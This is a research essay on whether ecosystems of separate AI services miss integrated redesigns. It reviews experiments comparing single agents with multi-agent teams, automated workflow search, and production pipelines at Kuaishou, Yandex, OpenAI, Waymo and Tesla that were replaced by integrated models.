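Data about the whole job could matter more. The scanning company has images and text, and the answering company has questions and answers. A law firm that kept the original contracts and its lawyers' final answers would have examples of the complete task, and could train one system to go from scan to answer. Training could correct the errors caused by crossed-out clauses without anyone noticing that those clauses were the problem. Engineers at Canon or Nikon had no comparable way to improve an architecture without understanding it.

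Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, has argued that AI agents will outcompete AI tools. As Shah recalls the argument, agents can improve things that tools can't, including their own thinking. Shah points out that in Drexler's ecosystem, separate services would make those improvements for the others. He still agrees with the general conclusion, because he expects large gains from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

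The outsider might also build the integrated system out of the ecosystem's own products. In the discussion of Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai asks why somebody wouldn't connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and let the combined system use other services over the internet. Someone could also hire development services to help design a new agent. Shah thinks Drexler would distinguish a chain of connected services from an agent trained as a whole to pursue a single long-term goal. But if outsiders can assemble or commission a powerful system this easily, developers inside the ecosystem can too.

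This puts the last two steps in tension. The easier it is for an outsider to build the better system, the less plausible it is that every insider will fail to build it, but if it is hard to build, the winner is more likely to be a large company that already sells services. The argument is strongest at intermediate difficulty, when success depends on something few insiders have, such as records of the whole job or freedom from contracts that fix the interfaces.

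### Redesign as a service

AI systems may eventually do much of the searching and rebuilding themselves. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. This is far from the fully automated development Drexler described, but it weakens an analogy with firms whose human engineers had to do all the redesigning.

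Drexler notes that training each additional person is expensive, while copying a trained model costs little more than downloading it. A company that finds a better way to divide the work can therefore move every copy to it at once. If retraining takes a month, outdated knowledge may hold a developer back for only about a month after it recognizes the problem. The people who manage the contracts, tests and safety approvals may still need much longer to adapt.

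Fast retraining mainly solves the problem of implementing a redesign. Somebody still has to decide that the current arrangement is worth reconsidering, and Drexler's account of how new services arise doesn't fully explain who would. He imagines all possible tasks as a space, with each service covering part of it like a tile. A computer could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers, with each task close to the services suited to it. When a request falls into a gap between the tiles, a development service builds a new service to fill it.

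This process could work very well for unmet needs, but an architectural innovation usually appears where products already exist. The contract services leave no obvious gap, because every customer who asks for an answer gets one, so a development service that responds only to gaps would not change them. To find the better design, it would also have to test alternatives to services that already work, for example by regularly training an integrated rival and comparing the results.

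That would take more than asking for improvements. If the scanning company asks a development service to reduce transcription errors, the service may just transcribe the crossed-out words more accurately. The company should ask for correct answers to questions about contracts, and the service would need permission to change both products. In 2019 Drexler expected that people would, for some time, keep defining the range of designs that automated searches could explore. If they define that range around the existing interfaces, even a very capable AI researcher can miss system-level redesigns, as firms have.

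The developer can avoid this by giving the AI system a broader task and access to the whole chain. An AI researcher that can read the documentation for a thousand services may notice connections that no human specialist would have time to find. But it could be able to write code and run experiments quickly without being able to find these connections reliably. Anthropic's estimate also concerns work inside one company, so it doesn't show that AI systems can reorganize products that belong to several companies with conflicting interests.

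### Delay or displacement

When an ecosystem of AI services misses a redesign, users may get the benefits late, or existing companies may lose customers to an outsider. Suppose a better way to combine several services becomes possible in 2030. In one case, nobody notices until 2033, when an integrator inside the ecosystem finds it and the developers adapt. Users miss three years of better service, but the existing companies may survive. In the other case, an outsider finds it in 2030 and starts selling it in 2031. The developers don't understand why it works until 2033 and need another year to match it, by which time many of their customers may have left.

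The developers miss the redesign for three years in both cases. The cases differ in whether an outsider sees it during that time and can keep its lead long enough to take their customers. If the developers could copy the new system within a month of its release, the outsider would have little time to profit. But if they couldn't get the necessary data, or customers had already rebuilt their own software around the new system, the developers might lose those customers even after they understood it.

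An outsider can also displace individual developers without ending the ecosystem. If the law firm sells its combined contract system through an ordinary interface, other programs can use it as one larger service. The scanning and answering companies lose business, but the ecosystem gains a product. This seems more likely than one integrated system replacing every service at once, and it fits Hanson's picture of lumps of different sizes. Drexler wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in January 2025 that obvious obstacles may prove illusory and that advances will "flow through new channels". A company that refuses to change its interface may lose its customers.

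Delay could even help safety. Drexler hopes people will have advanced services before dangerous agents appear, and will use that time to build defenses. Wei Dai doubts there will be much time, because anyone with access to the services could use them to build an agent. If developers are slow to discover powerful integrated designs, people could have longer to prepare. But if only one outsider discovers them, everyone else may be preparing for the wrong kind of system.

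## Experiments that compare divided and unified AI systems

Researchers can rearrange an AI system without changing its parts, which is rarely possible with a machine. They can run the same language model as a single agent or as a multi-agent system. A single agent works through a task step by step, using tools such as web search, and keeps everything it has read and done in one record, called its context. In a multi-agent system, several copies of the model take different roles, keep separate contexts and send each other messages. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the components stay the same and only the links between them change, so a difference in results should come from the arrangement.

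### Equal computing budgets

That reasoning fails if one version uses more computation than the other. A team of five agents that talk for three rounds calls the model about 15 times, while a single agent may call it once. Extra calls help even if the agents never talk, because a program can collect several independent answers and pick the most common one.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites results from Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a simple vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. After the same agents debated, they were right 71.5% of the time, so the discussion used extra computing and lowered accuracy by about three points.

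The same audit covers nine studies. A team beat a single answer in 123 of its comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the team was compared with a vote instead. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so these counts don't show how often teams fail in general.

To show that a team of AI agents helps, researchers have to compare it with a unified system that had at least as much computing. To show that the team doesn't help, they need a unified system that does as well without using more computing than the team did.

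Researchers comparing these systems also have to decide which tokens (short pieces of text) to count. In a pilot for Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A team has to read much of the same text several times, so a count of all its tokens would mostly measure rereading. Yang and Shi therefore counted only the tokens each system wrote. A customer who pays for both reading and writing might prefer to count both.

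### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

The broadest comparison is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025). They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as a single agent and in four kinds of team, keeping prompts and tools the same across 260 configurations. The table gives the average share of tasks solved by one agent and by two of the team types. Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a coordinated team, one agent assigns the work and checks it.

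| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| **Office tasks** | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| **Web research** | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| **Repairing software** | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| **Crafting in Minecraft** | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Agents that debated each other did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%). The average change relative to a single agent was close to zero across all tasks and team types.

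Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why the results for finance and crafting differed so much. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and took several more steps without covering the question broadly enough. A team gave news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and the coordinator combined their findings. Each agent could do its part without knowing much about the others' work.

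A single agent crafted a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving six pieces of diorite into place. A team given the same task assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work. The messages between them used up budget that the task needed. As with the simulated firms, the right division depends on which parts of the problem affect each other.

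The budgets in this experiment were only roughly equal. Kim and colleagues report the same average number of reasoning tokens for every system, but coordinated teams took 27.7 turns on average and single agents took 7.2. If the extra turns gave the teams more computing, that may explain some of their gain in finance, and it makes their losses in crafting more convincing.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of a model and a set of tasks, though each combination had only 20 tasks. The term in their statistical model that produces the threshold was also no longer statistically significant under a stricter test.

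Extra agents may not help very weak models either. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), small models consistently failed to benefit from them. With larger models, performance on reasoning tasks fell sharply once the team grew past its best size, while performance on knowledge tasks fell less. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared one agent with teams of up to seven on command-line tasks. Accuracy rose only if the model was capable enough, and peaked at an intermediate level of complexity.

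Large teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their data that six agents would need about 69 turns for a task and ten agents about 157. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of around eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent when building applications, but this doesn't show that they built better applications.

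### A failure at a handover

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in customer service, where an agent has to follow company policy while a customer supplies information bit by bit. They ran six models through about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the team version, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, only a database agent could use tools, and a third agent advised on policy.

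The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. In two combinations, a single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would do better, but it scored 13 and 22 points lower.

The records show that one place where the team lost information was the handoff from the orchestrator to the database agent. When a customer asks the airline to change a flight, for example, the orchestrator decides what to do and writes an order for the database agent. But only the database agent has the tool definitions, which list the available commands and the details each one requires. In the experiment, 13% of such orders named a tool that didn't exist and 19% labelled a detail wrongly, and the system corrected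 these. The database agent refused or diverted another 41% and reported back. The system carried out only 25% exactly as written.

Every refused order led to more planning and more messages, which used up the same budget. With Gemini 3 Flash on the telecom tasks, 68% of the team's conversations ended because the budget ran out, and the team's success rate was 11%, compared with 91% for the single agent. Even when Yang and Shi removed the limit in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

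A single agent doesn't need this handover, because the customer's request and the tool definitions are in the same context. The team had the same information, but it was split among the agents. Chrysler's first attempt at buying windshield wipers from written specifications went wrong in a similar way.

In a small trial, Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the tool definitions, and the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written. They didn't repeat the full experiment with this change, so part of the 28 points may be due to one bad interface that a better designer would have avoided. The simulated customer also affected the results. In the combination that ended in a tie, the team led by 10 points with a different simulated customer.

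### What messages leave out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general argument for why handovers lose information. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has C could always write the messages M itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them. So having C can't be worse than having M, and it is better whenever the messages leave out something useful.

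This guarantee applies to a perfect reader. Real models overlook things in long or confusing text, and a team that breaks up the text may help them. Tran and Kiela therefore tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts, giving every system the same limit on tokens for thinking. These are average accuracies across four models and two sets of questions:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of agents | Debating agents |
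|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| **1,000** | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| **10,000** | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, none of the systems had room for much useful reasoning. From 1,000 tokens up, the single agent did best on average, but debate nearly matched it at large budgets. The chain is the closest comparison to the single agent, because it also reasons one step at a time and differs mainly in passing its intermediate results on as messages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain got 124 questions wrong that the single agent got right. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer.

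The chain did better than the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the question's context with random ones. It didn't do better when they added irrelevant sentences or deleted text. Dividing the work may therefore help when misleading material would disrupt a single line of reasoning.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a harder case, in which no agent started with all the facts. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favored a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents, after debating, chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private facts in only 6% of cases. Agents that received messages about unrelated problems scored 24.8%, so the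 real discussion may have done harm by keeping everyone on the wrong candidate.

The model in this test was small, with 8 billion parameters. A larger reasoning model solved all 50 problems when it had every fact, but none when the facts were split among agents. Private reasoning made up 94% of its text. Newer models may share information better, but the test is worth repeating because it resembles an ecosystem in which each company holds different data, and no single agent can have all the facts until the companies agree to pool them.

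Other evidence comes from the records of failed teams, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of the study covered five systems and 150 tasks, and clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough to fix the problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger, later collection of more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

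Some of these failures are mundane. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system called AgentVerse, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On two of three tests, more than half of its failures happened because an agent's output was in the wrong format, so the system never produced an answer. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Such records show how teams of agents fail, but a controlled comparison is needed to measure how often a single agent would have done better.

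### One agent in every role

A multi-agent system divides both the work and the context, but the work can be divided into steps without dividing the context. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) takes workflows designed for several agents and has a single agent play all the roles in turn, in one conversation. The agent still plans, solves and reviews in the prescribed order, but it keeps everything it has read when it changes roles.

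The single agent and the team had close results when both used GPT-4o mini and workflows from AFlow, an automatic design program. The single agent scored 91.1% to the team's 90.1% on a coding test, and 92.9% to 93.6% on school math problems. The team was clearly better on questions that draw on several documents, scoring 72.1 to 68.4. The single agent cost less, for example 53 cents instead of $1.44 on the document questions, although these costs assume that the model perfectly reuses its earlier processing of the conversation. On five of the six tests, the single agent following the workflow also beat the same model answering directly. The steps themselves therefore seem useful, and running them in separate contexts seems to add little.

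This method can't reproduce a team of different models, which is what an ecosystem of AI services would often be. In a pilot, a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on a reading test, compared with 83.1 for the same kind of workflow using only GPT-4o mini and 86.8 using only Haiku. On the document questions, the combination scored slightly higher than either single-model workflow. One pair of models is too little evidence to show what a well-chosen combination could do.

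*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A program improved the instructions for a single agent and for a team, each allowed the same number of model calls. The team scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Improving the single agent's instructions had raised its score by 9.7 points.

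AI companies have publicly disagreed about whether to divide work among several agents. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which several agents search in parallel, and reported that it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to Tran and Kiela's summary of this account, much of the system's advantage comes from the extra computing. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued against building multi-agent systems that year, because agents that each see only part of the context make conflicting decisions.

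Both are developers' reports on their own products, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Both may be right, because a research question often divides into separate searches, like the merger question, while changes to one program have to fit together. Kim and colleagues' results support the point about programs only weakly, since a coordinated team lost just one or two points on software repair.

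### Automatic search for better arrangements

People chose nearly all of the arrangements so far. A program can also look for them, and *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced an influential way to do it, called Meta Agent Search. It keeps an archive of designs and repeats these steps:

1. A language model, called the meta agent, reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as computer code.
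2. It reviews the design twice to make sure that it is new.
3. A program tests the design on sample tasks. If the code fails, the meta agent can revise it up to five times.
4. The design and its score go into the archive.

Because the meta agent writes ordinary code, it can change both the parts (the instructions for each agent) and the links (which agent does what, in which order, and which agents see the result). It can change several at once, so in the earlier example of two parts that only work well together, it could reach the best product in one step. It doesn't retrain the underlying language model, so it can't find designs that require end-to-end training.

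Later programs differ in how much they are allowed to change. The search in the ALFWorld experiment could rewrite only the agents' instructions. AgentSquare recombines ready-made modules, according to *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025). This makes the search more efficient, but it may miss a design that needs different modules.

OneFlow, introduced in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, can change both instructions and links, and it counts cost as well as accuracy. It starts with a single agent that simply answers the question. In each of 20 rounds, it picks one of the better workflows found so far, or the original agent. One language model studies that workflow's mistakes and proposes an improvement, and another revises the proposal to save money. OneFlow then tests the result and gives it the score

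α × performance − β × cost

where α and β set how much each matters. If β were zero, a workflow that doubled the cost for a tiny gain would count as progress.

OneFlow tended to find workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions. On the coding test, its workflow scored 91.6% and cost 2.6 cents to run, while AFlow's scored 90.1% and cost 19.8 cents. OneFlow also beat a vote among five answers on all six tests while costing less to run, so it passes the fair test for a gain. But the vote did suspiciously badly on some tests. On a set of harder math problems, it scored 37.7%, while one direct answer from the same model scored 51.3%. The running costs also exclude the cost of searching for the workflow.

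Other results are less favorable. Jwalapuram and colleagues, whose work Yang and Shi summarize, found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers, while costing up to ten times as much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit includes a design method that led its rivals by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed them by 2.4 points in a later audit.

The searches mostly recombine familiar steps such as drafting, reviewing and voting, and none discovered an arrangement that experts had overlooked. But OneFlow's tendency to choose small teams is a useful result, because it suggests that some builders of large teams had never checked whether they needed so many agents.

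### A test for blindness

When a team of agents scores worse than a single agent, the result shows that dividing the work lowered performance, but not whether the team's builders could see the alternative. Yang and Shi knew about both designs because they built them. A company may also divide a system for reasons other than accuracy, such as speed or keeping customers' data away from most of the agents.

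The experiments also test only some of the ways a system could be integrated. The argument about AI services requires that some better systems can be reached only by changing several parts together. These results make that more plausible, because they show that the arrangement alone can matter a lot. But the single agents used the same model as the teams, with no joint training, so the experiments probably understate what integration could gain. Most of the models are also well behind the best ones now available. Even the October 2026 experiment by Yang and Shi used GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models might write better messages, or they might need a team even less.

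Researchers could test for blindness directly with services like the two contract services that mishandled crossed-out clauses. They would give both services to many groups of developers or AI research agents and let every group change anything. Half of the groups would see only each service's score on its own test, and half would see the final answers. If far more of the groups that saw the final answers found the joint redesign, measuring each part separately would be a cause of the blindness. If hardly any group found it, the redesign would be hard to find even with better measurements.

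## AI pipelines in use that were replaced by integrated models

Developers have already replaced some AI pipelines with integrated models in products that millions of people use. A pipeline is a chain of separately built models or programs in which each passes its output to the next. The main examples here are video recommendation, voice assistants and self-driving cars.

Whether a replacement suggests that the pipeline's owner was blind to a better design depends on who made the change. A company that redesigns its own pipeline has evidently noticed that another arrangement might be better. If an outsider builds the better system while the owner keeps improving its separate stages, the owner looks more like Kasper, which dismissed Canon's aligner as a copy.

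### Choosing the next video

Kuaishou, a Chinese company, runs a short-video app and a lighter version of it, with about 400 million daily users. At peak times its servers receive more than 400,000 requests a second and must answer each in less than half a second. Traditionally, retrieval models picked candidate videos from an enormous catalogue, a pre-ranking model narrowed them down, and a ranking model ordered the rest.

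Stages with separate targets can work against each other. If retrieval learns to find videos that people click on, while ranking learns to find videos that people watch to the end, a dull-looking video that nearly everyone finishes may never reach the ranking model, however good that model is. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes conflicts of this kind in Kuaishou's pipeline, among hundreds of goals introduced at different stages. The pipeline was also inefficient, because more than half of the resources for serving users went to communication and storage.

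OneRec replaces the stages with one generative model. Each video has a three-part code, from a broad category to finer detail. The model takes a user's viewing history as input and generates the codes of the videos to show next, much as a language model generates words. Kuaishou then trains it further with rewards for good recommendations. In the version that performed best, a separate reward model also scores OneRec's candidates and selects among them.

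The engineers compared OneRec with the old pipeline by measuring how long people spent in the app. They regard a change of 0.1% as statistically significant.

| Change in time spent | Main app | Lite app |
|---|---|---|
| **OneRec alone, against the old pipeline** | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| **OneRec with the reward model, against the old pipeline** | +0.54% | +1.24% |
| **OneRec with the reward model, against the old pipeline without caching** | +0.20% | +0.55% |

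By itself, OneRec only matched the old pipeline on time spent, and people "liked" at least 2% fewer videos. The improvement came when a second model made the final selection.

Caching explains the third row. At busy times, the old system saved computation by showing videos left over from a user's earlier request. OneRec took over these requests, about a quarter of the total, so some of its advantage came from showing fresh results. The gain was less than half as large against an old pipeline that also computed every list afresh. But OneRec answered only some of the requests in its test group, so these averages may understate its effect on those requests.

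OneRec reduced costs much more than it increased viewing. Kuaishou's engineers put its running cost at 10.6% of a traditional pipeline's. In the company's local-services business, it raised the value of sales by 21% and took over all of the traffic.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second version, which increased time spent by a further 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on the lite one. When it answered every request from a test group of 1% of traffic, likes, comments and similar responses rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on the lite one. A company that looked only at time spent might have missed that fall. Some of the old pipeline's goals concerned the people who make videos, and a goal that belongs to one stage can disappear when the stage is removed.

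### What stayed divided

Kuaishou has since divided some of the work again. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a slow model that reasons about a user's interests and a fast one that produces recommendations in real time. In a ten-day test in part of the local-services business, using the slow model to retrieve candidates raised revenue by 4.5%, feeding its conclusions to the fast model raised it by 4.6%, and doing both raised it by 8.2%. In the third quarter of 2026 the company was also extending its use of GoalRank, a generative model for re-ranking short videos, according to Yicai's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026), so a separate re-ranking stage probably survives there too.

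The Russian company Yandex went further in a test on its music service. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a pre-ranking stage and a final ranking stage. The number of active users rose by 1.41%, and the model responded about as quickly as the old pipeline. The new model still has one part that proposes tracks and another that ranks them, but both use the same encoding of the listener's history, and Yandex trains them together. The ranking part learns from the scores of a larger ranking model that needs too much computing power to run for every listener.

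Elsewhere, generative models have mostly become a new stage in existing pipelines. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list systems at the shopping site Taobao that pass 1,000 or 1,500 candidates to a ranking model, and one at Pinterest that passes 100. They argue that the best version of OneRec is again a retrieval stage, because it generates 512 candidates and the reward model chooses among them.

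Chen and colleagues also found that developers' usual measure of these models hid a fault. Developers commonly finish training a generative recommender with reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes some items and gains or loses points for each. They mostly check whether the user's next choice appears among the first ten results. But a retrieval stage passes on hundreds of results, so its most important job is to include the right item anywhere on the list.

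Chen and colleagues therefore checked the whole list. On a set of office products, reinforcement learning improved the top ten suggestions, but the share of users whose next choice was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. In each training example, the model proposes 16 items. If the user's recorded choice is among them, the model gains points for that item and loses points for the other 15. Many of those 15 are sensible suggestions that similar users later chose, and the penalties also lower them on those users' lists.

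A small change to the training recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 lost points and kept the improvement at the top of the ranking. The losses were much smaller on the other four datasets, and all five are public collections of product reviews rather than company systems. Still, this is a good example of an information filter in AI development. Developers kept using a measure suited to models that show their first few results directly to users, even for models that feed another stage. One team with access to the whole ranking was enough to find the problem and largely fix it.

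### Speaking to a computer

A conventional voice assistant has separate components for speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue management and speech synthesis, according to *VISAGENT* (2026), which describes a voice system for a telephone hotline. The recognizer is designed to produce an accurate transcript, and the synthesizer to produce natural-sounding speech. Plain text connects them, so the language model receives the same input whether a caller says "fine" angrily or cheerfully.

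OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's voice pipeline with GPT-4o, a single model it announced in May 2024. The pipeline had run three models in sequence and took an average of 2.8 or 5.4 seconds to reply, depending on which language model it used. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o answered speech in about a third of a second. It could also respond to tone of voice and background sounds, which the pipeline had lost when it transcribed speech to text.

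Pipelines have nevertheless remained competitive. In *AzeroS* (2026), most integrated speech models did significantly worse than pipelines on VoiceBench, but the integrated models did better on AIR-Bench, where emotion, tone and speaking style matter. The paper's own integrated model, also called AzeroS, scored 72.9 on VoiceBench. A pipeline from the same family of language models scored 76.1, and the language model alone scored 77.5 when it received the questions as text. Using speech therefore lowered the score by 1.4 points for the pipeline and 4.6 for the integrated model.

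Some integrated models may still work like pipelines internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of speech models against pipelines built on the same language models, which makes the comparison fairer. One model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching pipeline, as though it first turned the speech into text. Another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently from its pipeline. With background noise, the pipelines did better than the integrated models.

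The speech models kept information about how a person was speaking but didn't use it. Connecting speech directly to the language model therefore brings little benefit until developers also train the model to respond to tone. A developer who tried the direct connection without this training could reasonably conclude that the connection wasn't worth having, like each team in the earlier example of two parts that only work well together. These results come from research models, and the best commercial voice systems may do better.

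### Driving a car

Engineers traditionally divided self-driving software into perception, which identifies what is around the car; prediction, which estimates where other road users will go; and planning, which chooses a path. A perception model can score very well at detecting objects and still leave out something the planner needs, such as that a van ahead is on fire.

Waymo, whose cars carry passengers without a driver, now trains its driving model end to end. Waymo explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the model's components pass each other learned numerical representations, which can hold much more information than a list of objects. During training, corrections based on the final output pass back through all the components, so the perception component can learn to provide the information used for planning.

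But Waymo deliberately kept some of the old divisions. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which engineers use for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. A separate program in the car checks each path the model generates. Within the model, one component quickly combines camera, laser and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the first may detect that the lane is physically clear, while the second can indicate that the car should take another route.

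Waymo's earlier research prototype, EMMA, had a more fully integrated design that went directly from camera data to driving decisions. It wasn't ready for use because it had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Waymo (2026) still considers models that combine vision and language too slow for real-time control, and uses them for slower reasoning alongside the fast component.

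Tesla also redesigned its own system. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single end-to-end network for city streets, according to its release notes. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, is the closest of the three to an outsider because it chose end-to-end learning from the start and had no such system to replace.

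The published safety figures don't show which design is better. By late 2025 Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. That figure compares the whole service with human drivers. To show what integration added, Waymo would have to publish a comparison with its earlier software on the same roads.

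*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August 2026. In it, Waymo's vice president of onboard software argues that rivals add risk by relying on single end-to-end systems, because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since newer companies could catch up faster if a single model were enough. But Waymo clearly knows about the alternative and has reasons for rejecting part of it.

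### Standard interfaces for separate systems

While some companies were combining the components inside their products, others were making separate products easier to connect. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common way for AI applications to use outside tools and data. A company offers a tool through a server that lists the available actions and the information each one requires. An AI application reads the list, its model requests an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result. A common standard can reduce the software needed to connect 10 applications to 20 tools from as many as 200 separate pieces, one for each pairing, to 30, one for each application and each tool.

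Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, connects whole agents. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do, and other agents can send it tasks without knowing how it works inside. OpenAI and Google both adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol during 2025, and that December Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers. Both protocols now belong to projects under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Competitors rarely agree on one interface this quickly, though the number of servers is little indication of how often people use them.

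These standards make it much easier for integrators to try new combinations of existing services, but they help less when the services themselves have to change. In the earlier example of scanned contracts, an integrator could use a standard interface to connect the two services in an afternoon, but the crossed-out lines would still be missing from the text. Waymo sends training corrections back from one of its own components to another, but neither protocol is designed to do this between different companies' models.

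Integrated models can also be combined with standard interfaces. The hotline system in *VISAGENT* lets callers speak naturally to several different agents through a common speech interface. The company running such a system could replace the whole voice pipeline with one model and keep the agents separate.

### Who made the changes

In every case where an integrated model replaced a company's existing pipeline, the company made the change itself:

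| Pipeline | Who introduced the integrated design | What stayed separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Kuaishou's video recommendations** | Kuaishou | The reward model that selects among candidates |
| **Yandex Music's recommendations** | Yandex | Proposing and ranking, as two parts of one model |
| **ChatGPT's voice mode** | OpenAI | Little is public |
| **Waymo's driving software** | Waymo | The program that checks each path |
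| **Tesla's driving software** | Tesla | Little is public |

The record is clearest for Kuaishou and Waymo. Kuaishou employees wrote the first paper on the new design, *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reported a 1.6% increase in watch time. Kuaishou later told its shareholders that it had launched the model. In an account of its AI work, Waymo (2024) quoted its head of research on the opportunity to build a "Waymo Foundation Model". The company described that model in detail about a year later.

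These replacements count against a strong version of the blindness argument, because the companies had working pipelines, specialists in each stage and every opportunity to keep improving the stages one at a time. Kuaishou seems to have expected that its organization would have to change, since it started with the cached requests partly to work out how its teams should collaborate on the new system.

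These cases are weaker evidence against blindness in an ecosystem of separate companies, because each company controlled its whole pipeline. Yandex could replace 15 candidate generators without asking 15 suppliers to give up their business. In that respect, the companies were more like Shimano, which already made all the parts it redesigned, than a firm that made only bicycle chains. None of the cases shows what happens when separate companies own the stages and the better design would put some of them out of business.

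The redesigns also weren't purely architectural. OneRec changed both how the system finds a video and how the stages fit together, so it is at least partly a radical innovation in Henderson and Clark's table. Waymo's redesign is closer to an architectural innovation, since its model still has recognizable parts for perceiving the road and choosing a path, but they are now trained together.

Kuaishou didn't invent the approach. Its engineers credit TIGER, which Rajput and colleagues published in 2023, as an early example of recommending items by generating codes for them. The first OneRec paper followed about two years later. The published papers don't show whether Kuaishou needed all that time to make the idea work for hundreds of millions of people, or whether nobody there took it seriously for part of it.

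All of these cases are also successes, which companies have good reason to publish. A company that never noticed a better design has nothing to report. Companies whose integrated models failed may not publish either, which can make integration look better than it is. A fairer test would list the AI pipelines in use in 2023, record who owned each stage, and follow all of them, including those that nobody has redesigned.
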